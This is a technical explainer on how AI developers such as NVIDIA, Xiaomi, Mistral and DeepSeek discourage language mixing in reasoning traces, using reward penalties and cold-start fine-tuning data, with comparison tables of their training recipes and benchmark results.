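NVIDIA penalizes language mixing only when the prompt is entirely in English, which avoids having to judge English words in Chinese text. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) applies the penalty during a training stage in which a reward model predicts how good people would find a response. That model's scores have no upper or lower limit, so a fixed deduction might be far too small or too large. Instead, any response whose trace or summary contains non-English tokens receives a score 10 points below the lowest in the batch.

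Suppose four responses to an English prompt score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the one scoring 4 contains a Chinese phrase. If the lowest score in the whole batch is 0, that response gets −10.

| Response | Score | Advantage without penalty | Advantage with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only, weakest | 1 | −1.34 | 0.38 |
| English only | 2 | −0.45 | 0.57 |
| English only, strongest | 3 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
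| Mixed | 4 | 1.34 | −1.72 |

With the penalty, training discourages the best response most and encourages all three English responses, including the weakest. The difference between the weakest and strongest English responses shrinks from 1.79 to 0.38, so training on this group mostly teaches the model to avoid other languages and teaches it much less about quality. Once mixing is rare, most groups contain no penalized response, and the ordinary scores matter again.

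A single foreign word incurs the same penalty as a whole trace in Chinese. This strongly discourages even brief switches, which a reward based on the share of words in the target language barely penalizes. But like M-Thinker's strict check, it doesn't reward the model for reducing mixing without eliminating it. Legitimate uses of another language, such as quoting a French title, could also trigger the penalty.

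When a response includes a reasoning trace, NVIDIA's reward model scores only the final summary, because NVIDIA hadn't trained the model on traces. The language penalty is therefore the only part of the quality score that depends on the trace's content. NVIDIA's reason was practical, but the choice is also in line with the concern that grading traces could teach models to write misleading ones.

The English-only condition also means that the penalty doesn't teach the model which language to reason in when the prompt is in Japanese or French. An English-only penalty may be enough for a model used mainly in English, and evidence from other models suggests that keeping English traces in English reduces accuracy only slightly.

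### How many examples to use

Developers disagree more about how large a cold start should be than about whether it helps. Alibaba recommends as few examples and training steps as possible, but Xiaomi got poor results from a light cold start. It compared a version of MiMo that was lightly fine-tuned before reinforcement learning with one that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned version started out ahead but fell behind after only 500 steps, and Xiaomi judged that it had failed in both reasoning potential and final performance.

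Xiaomi later increased the number of fine-tuning examples from 500,000 to 6 million, and the resulting model was considerably better at mathematics, code, science and general dialogue. The examples taught the model skills as well as a style, and a 7-billion-parameter model may not acquire those skills as easily through reinforcement learning alone.

Alibaba's advice suits a large base model like its own, which needs only a pattern to follow and gains most of its accuracy later. Xiaomi's result doesn't contradict the advice for such a model, but it shows that a small amount of fine-tuning isn't always the safest choice. The content of the examples probably matters as much as their number. Neither company reports how dataset size affected language mixing or legibility, so their disagreement is about accuracy.

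Mistral tested a cold start most directly. It trained Magistral Medium with reinforcement learning alone, then used that model's correct traces as cold-start data for the 24-billion-parameter Magistral Small. It left out traces from early in Medium's training, when they were still short, and added Medium's responses to a large, varied set of other questions. About a tenth of the data were general instruction examples. Mistral found that varied questions mattered for the cold start, while reinforcement learning worked best with a small set of very clean, difficult ones.

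The table compares three versions of the small model.

| Benchmark | Reinforcement learning only | Examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 65.8 | 65.4 | 70.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 51.9 | 55.6 | 62.8 |
| MATH-500 | 95.4 | 93.2 | 95.9 |
| GPQA | 68.8 | 63.4 | 68.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 46.4 | 52.2 | 55.8 |

The cold start on readable traces improved the final result on every benchmark in the table except GPQA, where it made almost no difference. But the traces came from a larger and better model, so the small model learned mathematics and programming from them as well as a way of writing. A developer who only rewrites traces from a model of equal ability may not get the same gain.

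The cold start made the model's responses much less varied, which leaves reinforcement learning fewer alternatives to compare. Mistral compensated by relaxing the limit on how far a single update can raise the probability of an unlikely token. Alibaba's preference for a small cold start addresses the same concern, that a model which imitates too closely will explore too little.

Mistral's way of producing examples also avoids a weakness in DeepSeek's method. DeepSeek had another model rewrite R1-Zero's mixed-language, untidy traces, so the resulting text was no longer what R1-Zero had written while reaching its answers. Mistral could use Medium's traces without rewriting them because the language bonus had already trained Medium to write consistently. Small therefore learned from the text Medium had used to reach its answers, although Medium might not have relied on every step.

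### The recipes compared

In the table below, "not reported" means the developer's main account of the training doesn't mention the point. A dash means the question is open.

| Recipe | Readable seed traces | Language reward or penalty | Mixed traces filtered out | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes, rewritten from R1-Zero's output | Share of words in the target language | Yes | Slight loss in programming, measured in a 7B model |
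| Qwen3 | Yes, written by QwQ-32B | Not reported | Yes | Not reported |
| Kimi k1.5 | Yes, a small verified set | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Kimi K2.5 | Yes, written by earlier Kimi and in-house models | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Magistral Medium | No | Bonus of 0.1 | No seed traces to filter | 4.3 to 9.9 points lower than in English on AIME 2024 |
| Magistral Small | Yes, written by Magistral Medium | Bonus of 0.1 | Not reported | Not reported |
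| MiMo | In some versions | Penalty for mixing | – | Some mixing remained, with a risk of answering only in English |
| Nemotron-Cascade | – | Penalty for mixing, English prompts only | – | – |

The choice depends partly on whether a developer already has a working reasoning model. Alibaba had QwQ-32B when it trained Qwen3, and Moonshot had K2 Thinking when it trained K2.5, so both could select traces from an existing model. Mistral chose to train Magistral Medium without traces from any existing reasoning model, so it had to influence the language during reinforcement learning. Mistral then used Medium's traces as examples too, which shows that a model trained with a language reward can supply clean seed data for the next one.

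If a filter misses a certain kind of language mixing in one model's reused traces, the next model imitates it, and that model's output may then supply examples for a third. Human checks reduce this risk, but of these three developers, only Moonshot and Alibaba report using them to prepare the later model's responses, and Alibaba reports them only for answers that QwQ-32B kept getting wrong.

The choice also depends on which languages the developer wants to support. Filtering examples can be enough if most questions are in English or Chinese, the languages current models already tend to reason in. It is less likely to make a model reason in Thai or Korean unless the examples include those languages. Mistral wanted traces in every user's language, so it needed translated questions as well as a bonus. Even DeepSeek's combination of filtered examples and a language reward didn't ensure consistency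 in less favoured languages. Its later release R1-0528 still failed Zhang and colleagues' language test about half the time.

The reported performance losses are hard to compare because the developers measured different things. DeepSeek trained the same small model with and without its language-consistency reward. Mistral compared languages within one finished model, so its results reflect both the reward and the model's uneven knowledge of those languages. Alibaba and Moonshot published strong results for their complete pipelines. Those results show that a model trained on carefully selected examples can be highly accurate, but not how much the selection raised or lowered its accuracy.

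Developers who explain why they discourage language mixing mostly cite users' preferences. DeepSeek accepted a small loss of accuracy because people prefer traces in a consistent language, and Mistral considered mixed-language responses undesirable even when they made sense.
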